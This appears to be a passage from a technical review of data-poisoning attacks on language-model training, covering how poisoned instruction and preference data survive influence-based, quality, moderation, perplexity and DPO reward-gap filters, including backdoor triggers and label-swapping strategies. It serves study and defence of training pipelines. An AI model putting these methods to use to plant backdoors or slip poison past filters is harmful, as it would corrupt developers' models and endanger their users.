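With images, attackers have considerable control over the direction of the poison's gradient. In 2017, Koh and Liang used influence functions to make invisible changes to training photographs that flipped a model's prediction for a chosen test photograph. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) extended this kind of attack to large networks trained from scratch. It slightly altered correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient pointed in the same direction as the gradient of a test image with the wrong label. Changing 0.1% of the ImageNet training set was enough to make a network misclassify the chosen image.

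Geiping and colleagues matched the direction of gradients and ignored their size because size varies greatly during training. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) makes the same choice for world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. A direction-based selector also ignores gradient size, so an attacker who already optimizes a cosine could add the selector's cosine as a second objective. However, *Witches' Brew* didn't include a selector, and its attacker had a trained network with the same architecture as the victim's.

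Text is harder to control than images because an attacker can change a pixel slightly, but changing a word can alter the meaning of the whole example. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to calculate small edits to existing training data that would produce a chosen behaviour. On CIFAR-10, editing 0.2% of the images could work about as well as inserting openly poisoned ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that Infusion changed behaviour reliably only in vision models, and that its weaker effects on language models faded further with longer training.

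Rewriting whole examples may work better than making small edits. Li, Chen and colleagues rewrote whole examples to bring their poison's gradients closer to those of harmful data. They also studied training on data that already ranked in the top 10% for quality. Most of the model's updates had a negative cosine with a reference direction for safety, and the trained model gave more harmful answers. So real, well-written text can push a model away from safe behaviour. But a quality rating doesn't limit gradient direction, so these findings don't test the bound for a selector like LESS.

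### A direct attack on LESS

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied participants who manipulate influence scores while keeping their data useful. However, at least one study has attacked LESS directly. Ren and colleagues tested it, among other selectors, with poison that teaches a model to refuse harmless requests. Poison made up about 9–10% of the pool and the selector kept the top 15%, so enrichment could be at most 1 / 0.15 = 6.67. The retention rates below are calculated from the enrichment figures.

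| Model | Enrichment, unadapted poison | Enrichment, adapted poison | Retention, unadapted | Retention, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.85 | 5.18 | 28% | 78% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1.93 | 5.67 | 29% | 85% |

LESS preferentially selected this poison even before the attacker adapted it. Afterwards, about half of the selected training data was poison. The attacker again submitted the highest-scoring of several candidates and did not shape gradients directly, so a more thorough search might do better.

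The poison affected behaviour less than its enrichment would lead us to expect. The model trained on data selected by LESS refused 19% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples. With the difficulty score IFD, a similar enrichment (6.07) raised refusals to 94%. One possible reason is that poison has to resemble the developer's target to pass LESS, which weakens it, as expected from the geometry. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two selectors also kept different clean data and different poisoned examples.

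LESS did much better against false facts. Its enrichment was 0.09, so it kept only about 1% of the poisoned examples, while IFD and DEITA each concentrated the same poison more than threefold. Answers that contradict the validation examples may produce gradients that point away from the trusted direction. But Ren and colleagues compared all the selectors on one fixed pool, so the attacker may not have tuned these examples for LESS.

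In the attack, the attacker also had a faithful copy of the selector. To copy LESS, an attacker would need the developer's validation examples and a selection model trained on a sample of the developer's data. The Shadow Attack suggests that similar validation data might be enough, though its evidence comes from image classifiers. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, poison scored with an 8-billion-parameter model remained highly concentrated in a pipeline with a 32-billion-parameter model. That test used false facts, which LESS mostly rejected, so it is weak evidence of how well an imperfect copy of LESS would work for an attacker.

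### High scores and actual harm

Even an accurate influence score for each example may not identify the most harmful set of examples. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three backdoor settings. They kept the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same and changed only which examples carried the poison. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%.

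Selecting poison by ranking examples individually by estimated influence did worse, by an average of 30 percentage points, than selecting it with a model trained to predict the strength of a whole set. In some cases, choosing examples with ever higher influence estimates reduced the attack's success.

Muhamed and colleagues give two explanations: influence estimates are imprecise, and the effects of separate examples don't simply add up. Suppose two poisoned examples would each raise attack success by 10 percentage points alone. If they teach the model nearly the same thing, together they might raise it by only 12. An influence-based selector that scores examples one at a time can therefore keep a lot of redundant poison. This redundancy limits an attacker who just submits the highest-scoring examples. An attacker who can train the model repeatedly can look for a set that works well together,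 then check that its members pass the filter.

Imprecise estimates also affect defenders who use influence to look for poison. *f-INE* (2025) describes a case in which LESS gave a subtly biased text about Joe Biden a score close to zero.

### Changing the scoring model instead of the data

All the attacks so far alter the data. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, left the data unchanged and altered the model used to calculate the influence scores. Their attacker controls that model's training, perhaps in collusion with a data seller, and wants a particular example to rank near the top. The altered model has to be about as accurate as an unaltered one so that nobody notices the change.

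In the 2026 conference paper *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, Yadav and colleagues tested the attack on simple classifiers that used features from a pretrained image network. They picked 50 training images at random from each of three datasets and tried to move each one to first place in the influence ranking. They succeeded for 64% of the images from CIFAR-10, 88% from a dataset of pets and 74% from a dataset of general objects, while reducing accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points. The highest success rate, 94% on the pets, came with a 5.4-point drop in accuracy. A simpler method, giving the chosen image more weight in training, never moved one to first place. The researchers also proved that some examples have scores that no choice of model can manipulate.

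An outside supplier of training data doesn't normally have this kind of control. The attack is a greater concern when a developer obtains the scoring model, or the scores themselves, from someone else. LESS is a partial exception because its scoring model trains on a random 5% of the candidate data. If a tenth of the candidate data is poison, about a tenth of that sample will be too, so a supplier can influence the scoring model to some extent before it scores anything.

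## Can poisoned instruction data survive aggressive ranking?

The most direct test on language models is Bi-QSTO, an attack that Li, Chen and colleagues built to get past quality ranking. It searches for text that has a similar effect in training to openly harmful data but still meets a minimum quality score from DataMan. When DataMan discarded 90% of the data, it kept more than 90% of the strongest poison. Models trained on the remaining data gave much more harmful answers than models trained on clean data.

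### The Bi-QSTO experiment

The researchers made two kinds of poison. Harmful-seeded poison began as dangerous requests with compliant answers, while benign-seeded poison began as ordinary examples from the Dolly instruction dataset that had high self-influence. For each kind, they started with 500 examples and used the best 100 results.

Even the harmful-seeded examples look innocent. The published samples include questions about plotting a crime story and managing endangered animals, with conventional answers. LlamaGuard flagged 7 of the 100, compared with 87 of 100 openly harmful examples.

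Each set of 100 went into a pool with 1,900 clean Dolly examples. DataMan ranked the pool and discarded between 0% and 90% of it. The researchers then fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the remaining data and gave each model 330 dangerous requests. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the average ratings at a filtering rate of 90%:

| Poison in the pool | Poison retention rate | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 |
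|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.65 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Openly harmful | 0% | 1.87 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Bi-Anchor | 32% | 1.89 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| Self-Inf-N | 12–39% | 2.05 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Bi-QSTO, benign-seeded | 83–85% | 2.20 | 2.36 | 1.63 |
| Bi-QSTO, harmful-seeded | 91–92% | 3.30 | 4.01 | 3.43 |

Harmful-seeded Bi-QSTO is the only poison here that clearly succeeded on all three models. Openly harmful examples did more damage on every model at filtering rates of 0% and 10%, but Bi-QSTO overtook them at 30%.

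### When filtering strengthens the attack

In the Llama 2 experiment, poison made up 100 of 2,000 examples, or 5%. A filtering rate of 90% leaves 200 examples, and 91 of them were poison:

Poison share after filtering = 91 / 200 = 45.5%

Enrichment = 91% / 10% = 9.1

The highest possible enrichment was 10. DataMan kept 109 of the 1,900 clean examples, so each poisoned example it kept scored at least as well as about 94% of the clean data.

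Strict filtering raised the model's average harmfulness rating from 2.55 to 3.30. The filter removed nine poisoned examples, but the model still became more harmful because the filter also removed most of the clean data that had diluted the rest.

For the other two models, the rating hardly moved. It went from 3.94 to 4.01 for Llama 3 and from 3.42 to 3.43 for Qwen 2. But filtering made the clean-data models safer, probably because fine-tuning on a tenth as many examples wears away less of a model's training to refuse. Compared with clean data, the poison therefore did more harm after filtering on all three models:

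| Model | Rating above clean data, no filtering | Rating above clean data, 90% filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.30 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3 | 1.20 | 2.28 |
| Qwen 2 | 1.22 | 1.74 |

The quality requirement contributed little. Li, Chen and colleagues also made a version of the poison without the final search for higher quality, and only 42% of it earned DataMan's top rating, compared with 91% of the full version. After 90% filtering, the Llama 2 model trained with this version still scored 3.21, almost the same as the 3.30 with the full version. In this pool, a rating of 4 was apparently often enough for a poisoned example to survive.

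### Poison made from harmless examples

Benign-seeded poison passed the filter almost as easily, with an enrichment of more than 8, but it did little or no more harm than clean data. At 90% filtering, it raised the rating by 0.55 on Llama 2 and 0.63 on Llama 3, and lowered it slightly on Qwen 2. Across all six filtering rates and three models, its rating exceeded that of clean data in 10 of 18 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

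Dilution explains only part of this. Models trained on the 100 benign-seeded examples alone were rated 2.88, 2.71 and 1.96, compared with 3.58 to 4.32 for harmful-seeded poison. The trained model's published answers to dangerous requests were mostly a few words long. Guan and colleagues saw the same thing when they selected data by self-influence alone, the score Li, Chen and colleagues used to choose these seeds.

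*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar pattern in content moderation, where harmless data passes easily but does less damage than harmful data. In the Bi-QSTO experiment, both kinds of poison ranked near the top, but only one was dangerous. A high retention rate is therefore poor evidence of a successful attack. Developers also can't use the quality score to tell which surviving examples to worry about.

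The stronger attack requires harmful material to start from, but this is not much of an obstacle, since the researchers took theirs from existing research datasets.

### How reliable are the ratings?

A single automated judge scored all the main results. To check it, Li, Chen and colleagues had five language models rate the same 330 answers. The average ratings ranged from 3.17 to 3.58, with GPT-4o-mini giving the highest. Subtracting the full 0.41 difference from the Llama 2 result would still leave 2.89, well above the 1.65 for clean data. But the check covered answers from only one model, and no people rated them.

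The ratings also vary greatly across requests. For Llama 2 after 90% filtering, the variance is 2.93, a standard deviation of 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. The model evidently gave very harmful answers to some requests and still refused others. The mean over 330 requests is fairly precise, with a standard error of √(2.93 / 330) = 0.09.

That figure doesn't include variation between training runs, and the researchers report no repeated runs. Their results give a rough idea of how large this variation might be. At 90% filtering, DataMan removed every openly harmful example, so Llama 2 trained only on clean data. It scored 1.87, compared with 1.65 for the clean control. With Self-Inf-N, Llama 2's score fell from 2.37 to 1.86 when the filtering rate rose from 50% to 70%, although the filter kept 83% of the poison at both rates.

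Differences of up to about half a point could therefore be noise. The gap between harmful-seeded poison and clean data is at least three times that large, so it is very unlikely to be noise. The rise from 2.55 to 3.30 on Llama 2 is less certain, particularly as the rating dipped to 2.58 at a filtering rate of 70%. The small increases from benign-seeded poison may also be noise.

### A small pool with few top ratings

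The test pool was small, and 100 poisoned examples made up 5% of it. The selection had 200 places, so all the poisoned examples could fit. Keeping the same share in the 52,002-example Alpaca dataset would take about 2,600 poisoned examples. Li, Chen and colleagues varied the number of clean examples only between 900 and 2,900, and found that adding more of them made the poison less harmful.

The poisoned examples also had little competition for the top ranks. Most of the examples left after 90% filtering had a DataMan rating of 4 or 5, which suggests that top ratings were scarce in the clean data. By contrast, when Peng and colleagues rated a web corpus of 447 billion tokens, 38.8% of the documents received a 5.

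Suppose a pool has that many top ratings among its clean examples, and every poisoned example also earns a 5. The selector can't tell them apart and has to choose among them at random. If poison starts at 5% of the pool, its expected share after filtering is

5 / (5 + 0.388 × 95) = 11.9%

The poisoned share would rise to about 12% instead of 45%, however strict the filter. Coarse ratings limit how far an attacker can concentrate poison in a good pool, because nothing can score higher than 5. This limit would not apply if the selector used finer scores, or if the developer broke ties with a second score that the attacker could also raise.

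Li, Chen and colleagues offer a proof that quality filters can't remove all poison of this type. Suppose an attacker turns clean examples into poison and never changes an example's quality score Q by more than δ. Then for any cut-off τ,

P(Q(poison) ≥ τ) ≥ P(Q(clean) ≥ τ + δ)

If rewriting lowers a rating by at most one point and the cut-off is 4, the share of poison that passes is at least the share of clean data rated 5, which is 38.8% with the web figures. If the cut-off is 5, the lower bound is the share of clean data rated 6 or more, which is zero. The proof therefore guarantees that some poison survives a moderate filter, but not the strictest one. It also doesn't guarantee that the surviving poison does any harm.

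### Other models and other selectors

Harmful-seeded poison made with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model also worked on models the attacker had not used. After 90% filtering, the harmfulness rating was 4.05 for Llama 3, 2.85 for Qwen 2, 3.92 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 2.93 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers compared the two larger Llama 2 models only with versions without fine-tuning (1.10 and 1.11), so some of the increase may come from the fine-tuning itself.

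Poison made with each of the three smaller models was tested on all three. The choice of source model changed the rating by 0.11 to 0.74, and the choice of model to attack had a larger effect. So this attacker, unlike ALA's, doesn't need the developer's model.

QuRater and DEITA, which were not used to make the poison, also kept much more of it than of the comparison poisons, and the surviving examples still weakened refusals.

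Some of this transfer is to be expected, because a filter that keeps only the top 10% selects from the range where QuRater and DataMan largely agree. Peng and colleagues ranked 58,824 documents by QuRater's criteria and compared the results with DataMan's ratings. The two largely agreed at the top and bottom, while documents in the middle of QuRater's rankings had DataMan ratings anywhere from 3 to 5.

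Ren and colleagues had less success against DEITA with refusal poison, which passed slightly less often than clean data even after adaptation. The poison's content may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues trained DEITA's quality scorer on responses that ChatGPT had rewritten to be more helpful, detailed and relevant, and refusing a harmless request is none of these. Bi-QSTO's examples answer their questions, so the attacker can make them look good without weakening the attack as much.

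### Passing a safety filter

Several other attacks get past filters that look for harmful content, which is easier than ranking highly because the poison doesn't have to outscore other data. If 100 poisoned examples and 1,900 clean ones all pass the filter, the poison's share stays at 5%. If a selector then keeps the top 10% and the poison ranks like average data, only about 10 poisoned examples survive.

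Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Virus*, studied a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data after screening the data with a moderation model, Llama Guard 2. The attacker uploads 500 examples, 50 of them harmful and the rest mathematics problems. The researchers measured how often the resulting Llama 3 model gave harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous questions:

| Harmful examples in the upload | Share that passed the filter | Harmful answers |
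|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.1% |
| Openly harmful, no filter used | – | 55.8% |
| Openly harmful | 38% | 17.6% |
| Altered only to pass the filter | 100% | 14.1% |
| Altered to pass and to keep their training effect | 100% | 31.3% |

The third and fourth rows show that passing the filter wasn't enough. The roughly 19 openly harmful examples that got through did slightly more damage than 50 altered ones. Huang and colleagues found that altering the examples had changed the direction of their gradients, whose cosine with the original gradients was 0.83. At that angle, the component perpendicular to the original direction is 56% of the gradient's length. When the attack also aimed to preserve the direction, the cosine was 0.98 and the harm doubled.

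Virus and Bi-QSTO have similar aims but produce very different text. In Huang and colleagues' published example of Virus, part of an answer became a string of unrelated words. Llama Guard 2 accepted it, but a quality rater that scores coherence would probably mark it down. Bi-QSTO's text is readable and can pass both safety and quality filters. If LlamaGuard and DataMan judged the same 100 harmful-seeded examples, at least 84 passed both.

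Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, planted a backdoor using only harmless questions and answers. Training on this data makes the model begin its answer cooperatively whenever the trigger is present, and the model then tends to keep cooperating even if the request is dangerous. Ten percent of the 500 examples were poisoned, and a moderation model called DuoGuard screened the data with a strict threshold.

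After screening, the backdoor succeeded on 69% to 87% of triggered requests across four models. Five attacks that used openly harmful examples succeeded on at most 17%. Without the trigger, the models were about as safe as those trained on clean data. Kong and colleagues did not test a quality selector. Their trigger, an optimised string of tokens, might lower a quality rating, and the repeated answer format might lower the poisoned examples' rank in a selector that scores variety.

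In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave the filter an even greater advantage. They told one model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while it wrote short answers to ordinary instructions. They then deleted every answer that a word-pattern search or another model flagged as referring to the target. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target.

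A language model given a full description of the attack flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of this poison. After that model filtered the data, GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite in 22% to 66% of test questions, depending on the target, compared with 33% to 80% after 10% of the data was removed at random. Rewriting every answer with another model reduced the effect more, to between 8% and 60%. Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defences on the data in all, and none reliably stopped the attack.

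But every example in these main datasets was poison, so the poison's share is 100% before and after any filter, and enrichment is always 1. The results are strong evidence that inspection can miss poison, but they don't show whether poison survives ranking. In a mixed pool, answers of three or four words might rank below fuller ones under a selector like DEITA. However, some of Bi-QSTO's answers were just as short, so being short may not be enough to get poison filtered out.

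### Filters based on perplexity and loss

Some defences remove text with high perplexity, meaning text that a model predicts poorly, because inserted triggers often look out of place. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, poisoned 2% of the training data to plant a backdoor that makes a model follow instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The poisoned inputs contain repeated text, which is easy to predict, and had lower average perplexity than clean inputs. A filter that removes the highest-perplexity inputs would therefore remove clean data first. A second method, which searches for words that sharply raise perplexity, also failed because the trigger barely changed the perplexity.

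A selector that prefers hard text would tend to discard these inputs, because the property that protects them from an anomaly filter can count against them in a difficulty ranking. But Chen and colleagues measured the perplexity of the inputs, while scores such as IFD depend on the response, so their figures can't show how IFD would rank this poison.

With other poison, it makes almost no difference whether a selector keeps high or low scores. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a test on 10,000 training examples, 1% of which taught a model to refuse certain requests. Removing the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random removal would. Keeping that half instead would have kept the same 48%, for an enrichment of 0.96.

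## Which preference pairs do filters keep, and can an attacker supply them?

Researchers disagree about which preference pairs a developer should keep, and each choice is open to a different attack. If a filter keeps the pairs that a model finds hardest, an attacker can supply them by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in easy pairs. A filter that keeps only pairs a model agrees with should remove most swapped pairs, but it may keep poisoned pairs whose preferences are correct.

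### How a model learns from preference pairs

In the formulas below, x is the prompt in a preference pair, y_w is the chosen response and y_l is the rejected one. The older way to train on such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. The developer first trains a reward model to give each response a score r(x, y), on the assumption that

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

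QuRating makes the same assumption about pairs of texts. The developer then trains the language model with reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to produce high-scoring responses. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before preference training.

DPO combines the two stages. For any reward, the best model under that penalty has a known form:

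π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to response y, π_ref is the reference model's probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The difference is the implicit reward gap:

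Δ = β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The DPO loss for a pair is then

ℓ = −log σ(Δ)

The gap is positive if preference training has favoured the chosen response over the rejected one, and negative if it has done the opposite. The derivative of −log σ(Δ) with respect to Δ is −σ(−Δ), so the chain rule gives

∇ℓ = −β σ(−Δ) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−Δ) determines how strongly the pair pushes the model in that direction.

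| Gap Δ | Loss | Gradient weight σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

When DPO begins, the model and its reference are identical, so every pair has a gap of 0 and a weight of 0.5. To rank pairs by gap, a developer therefore needs a model that has already had some preference training.

### Small gaps, large gaps or the middle

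*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. These pairs have large gradient weights, and a gap of 0 means the model is as uncertain as possible about which response is better. The paper calls negative gaps undesirable and assumes in its main argument that good data has none, but its method ranks pairs by the signed value of the gap, so a pair with a gap of −3 is selected before one with a gap of 0.

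A method called SDPO does roughly the reverse. To keep training stable, it favours pairs that have large margins and on which reward models are fairly certain. The smallest-gap paper compared the two methods by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO on 10% of each of four datasets. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on a standard set of instructions, as judged by GPT-4o.

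| Dataset | Smallest gaps | SDPO | Random 10% | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 17.5% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.1% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Selecting pairs with small gaps gave the best results on three of the datasets and tied with using the full data on UltraFeedback, while SDPO did no better than random selection. But small-gap selection beat random selection by only about one percentage point, which is a weak reason to accept a security risk.

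Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue for keeping preference pairs of medium influence. They trained two small models with DPO on 5,000 pairs and estimated each pair's influence on 3,000 validation pairs. They then split the training pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training on each group separately.

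Training on low-influence pairs made the model worse at telling good responses from bad ones in new pairs. Zhang and colleagues think many of these pairs are mislabelled or ambiguous. High-influence pairs helped at first, but the model then overfitted, improving greatly on a few pairs and getting worse on many others. Only medium-influence pairs gave steady improvement.

Calculating influence took about ten hours for a 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that take about five minutes. The scores are the implicit reward gap and the difference in a pair's loss between the current model and a model trained on the validation set. Their method keeps pairs that score in the middle range on both.

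With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, this method kept 64% of UltraFeedback. Trained on those pairs, the model beat its version from before preference training in 84.0% of comparisons on UltraFeedback test prompts. The win rate was 77.6% with all the data, 74.8% with a random 64%, and 64.3% with only the pairs the method had dropped. Filtering with an external reward model, a common practice, reached 82.7%.

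The two papers agree that the pairs with the largest gaps aren't the best training data, but they disagree about the pairs with the smallest gaps. Zhang and colleagues found that gap and influence are positively correlated (0.67 on one model), so the pairs with the smallest gaps tend to be the low-influence pairs that did harm in their experiment. Neither paper's main comparison includes the other's selection rule.

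The conflict may arise partly because the methods calculate gaps with different models. The smallest-gap method uses a strong model that has already had extensive preference training, while Zhang and colleagues use the model they are about to train, after a short warm-up. A strong model probably gives fewer correctly labelled pairs negative gaps, so on well-labelled data its lowest-ranked pairs may really be close calls. The disagreement over the bottom of the ranking matters most to an attacker, because pairs with swapped labels should end up there.

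### Where a swapped pair ranks

Suppose the scoring model gives a pair a gap of 2. If someone swaps the chosen and rejected labels, the two terms in the formula change places and the gap becomes −2. The pair goes from near the end of a smallest-gap ranking to near the front. Its gradient weight on the scoring model rises from 0.12 to 0.88, a factor of

σ(2) / σ(−2) = e² ≈ 7.4

This conclusion is deduced from the formula, not from an experiment. It assumes that the scoring model has learned the honest preference and has not trained on the swapped pair.

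A simple model shows how much the choice of rule could matter. Suppose the gaps of honest pairs are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker swaps the labels on a very small, random set of pairs. The gaps of the swapped pairs then have mean −1.

| Selection rule | Swapped pairs kept | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest 10%, by signed gap | 76% | 7.6 |
| Smallest 10%, ignoring the sign | 10% | 1 |
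| Middle 60% | 12% | 0.2 |
| Largest 10% | 0.05% | 0.005 |

The signed ranking keeps pairs with gaps below −0.28, which include about three-quarters of the swapped pairs. Swapping labels reverses the sign of a gap but doesn't change its size, so a ranking that ignores the sign treats swapped and honest pairs alike. An attacker who chooses which pairs to swap can do better than these averages. For example, if they swap only pairs with gaps of 2 or more, the gaps become −2 or less and the signed ranking keeps all of them.

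A swapped pair passes a large-gap rule only if its gap was strongly negative before the swap, meaning the scoring model already scored the rejected response well above the chosen one. The swapped label would then match the model's ranking, so it would give the attacker little unless that ranking was wrong.

Long responses should make swapped pairs rank even lower. The gap sums log-probabilities over every token, so long responses can produce gaps further from zero in either direction. The pairs that the smallest-gap method selected from Skywork had slightly longer chosen responses than average (2,198 tokens against 2,057). Dividing by length would reduce this effect, but it lowered the accuracy of a reward model trained on the selected pairs from 75.9% to 74.2%.

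The factor of 7.4 doesn't apply directly to the model the developer trains. That model starts with a gap of 0 on every pair, so swapped and honest pairs start with equal weight. As it learns from the honest pairs, it should begin to score the response labeled as rejected higher in the swapped pairs, and their weight will rise. If the selector has filled the training set with swapped pairs, the model may learn the attacker's preferences instead.

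### Swapping the labels with the largest gaps

Attackers, like developers, can use the implicit reward gap to choose preference pairs. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*. Their attacker first trains a model on clean data with DPO, then picks the pairs with the largest gaps, adds a trigger to their prompts and swaps their labels. The aim is a backdoor that makes the model answer harmfully whenever the trigger is present.

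The test used 42,537 pairs from a public dataset about harmless behaviour. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after five epochs. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The second measure is the difference between the scores that a reward model trained on clean data gave to answers with and without the trigger. On both measures, higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

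| Pairs poisoned | GPT-4 rating, random pairs | GPT-4 rating, largest gaps | Reward difference, random pairs | Reward difference, largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

By GPT-4's ratings, poisoning the 0.5% of pairs with the largest gaps, about 212 pairs, worked as well as poisoning a random 4%. The advantage was smaller on the reward model, which gave 2.46 for the chosen 0.5% and 3.02 for the random 4%. Individual results vary quite a lot, since the random attack got a lower GPT-4 rating at 5% than at 4%. But choosing pairs by gap worked better than choosing them at random at every level from 0.5% upwards on both measures.

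Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poison. Swapping the 25% of labels with the largest gaps had about the same effect as swapping a random 50%, and Pathmanathan and colleagues consider this impractical. The 0.5% figure therefore applies only to backdoors. More training epochs made the attack stronger, as did a lower β, which lets the model move further from its reference.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried ranking pairs by how closely their gradients matched the average gradient. This worked better than choosing pairs at random, but not better than choosing them by the gap. Spreading the poison across different topics didn't improve the results.

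The victim model in this study trained on the whole poisoned dataset, with no selection step. But after the swap, a smallest-gap selector should rank the attacker's chosen pairs first, provided it uses a similar model that has not trained on them. If the selector kept 10% of the dataset, or about 4,254 pairs, including all 212 poisoned ones, the poisoned share would rise from 0.5% to 5%.

The choice of pairs depends heavily on the model. When Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the top 0.5% of pairs for three models, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, but Llama 2 had almost none in common with either. An attacker who ranks pairs with the wrong model may therefore lose much of the benefit of choosing them by gap.

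An attacker should find it easier to get pairs past the selector than to find the most effective ones. After the swap, a pair only has to fall in the lowest tenth of the developer's ranking, which should happen whenever the developer's model clearly prefers the original chosen response. In the smallest-gap paper, reward models trained on data selected by scoring models from three families reached similar accuracies, from 74.9% to 75.9%. The paper concludes that difficulty rankings are consistent across models, but similar accuracy is indirect evidence for that, and Zhang and colleagues found that the selected pairs differed considerably between model families.

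### Who can swap labels?

The attacker must be able to read the clean dataset, train a model on it, swap any label and edit the prompts. Someone who publishes a modified copy of a public dataset can do all of this, but a paid annotator sees only the pairs they are asked to label. An annotator who labels 2% of a dataset would have to swap a quarter of those labels to poison 0.5% of the total, and few of their pairs would be among those with the largest gaps. They would also need a way to put the trigger in the prompt.

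Many preference datasets no longer use human labels. In UltraFeedback, an automated system scores several responses to each instruction, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form the pair. An outsider who supplies only instructions to a system like this can't swap the labels directly. They could still try to write instructions that make the system score responses wrongly, or publish a finished dataset with their own labels.

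Users can attack a chatbot by voting on its answers, as Hillel and colleagues simulated. They can look for prompts that produce the preference pairs they want, but the model writes both answers in each pair.

### When the scoring model has trained on the poison

The image experiments showed that poisoned examples are no longer hard for a model that has learned the backdoor. The same can happen with preference pairs, which would reverse the deduction about swapped labels. Once the model has learned to prefer the harmful response whenever the trigger appears, the swapped pair has a large positive gap and a low loss.

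Pathmanathan and colleagues tested filters on a Mistral model trained on data with 5% poison. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Removing low-loss pairs instead caught about 60% of the poison the attacker had chosen by gap, but missed most of the poison chosen in other ways.

The DPO loss falls as the gap rises, so pairs with low loss have large gaps. If the low-loss filter also covered 10% of the data, a selector that kept those pairs would have kept 60% of the poison. Poison would have made up 30% of the selected data, six times its share of the full dataset. The large-gap rule would then keep most of the poison, though it should remove the same poison easily when it uses a clean scoring model.

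A developer therefore has to know what the scoring model was trained on before deciding which end of the ranking to distrust. Swapped pairs should have the smallest gaps under an older public model, but they may have the largest under a model trained on the candidate pairs themselves.

The rule that Zhang and colleagues recommend has an advantage here because it drops both ends. It also keeps more than half of the data, which limits how much it can concentrate poison. When it keeps 64%, the poison's share of the data can rise by a factor of at most 1 / 0.64 = 1.56, compared with 10 for a rule that keeps a tenth.

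The method still has two weaknesses. First, its warm-up lasts about one epoch, and poison that the model has only partly learned by then could have a gap in the middle of the range. Second, the validation set in the main experiments was a 20% sample of the same dataset. If outsiders supply the dataset, poison will be in the validation set too, and the model trained on that set will affect which pairs the filter keeps.

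Other anomaly detection methods did no better than the loss filter. One method, which works well on image backdoors, flags examples whose internal features lie far along the main direction of variation. It didn't separate poisoned preference pairs from clean ones, even when 5% of the pairs were poisoned. Grouping pairs by their gradients also failed, because the groups that were mostly poison contained only one to five pairs each.

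### Poison with correct preferences

Most attacks on preference data before 2025 used bad labels or bad pairs. RankPoison (2024) changed preference rankings, while Best-of-Venom (2024) added new poisoned pairs. Rando and Tramèr (2024) added a trigger to prompts and swapped labels to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, that attack on two-stage RLHF needed to poison 3–4% of the data, and choosing the pairs with the largest reward differences didn't make it more efficient. They suspect that training a separate reward model makes RLHF less sensitive to the choice of pairs.

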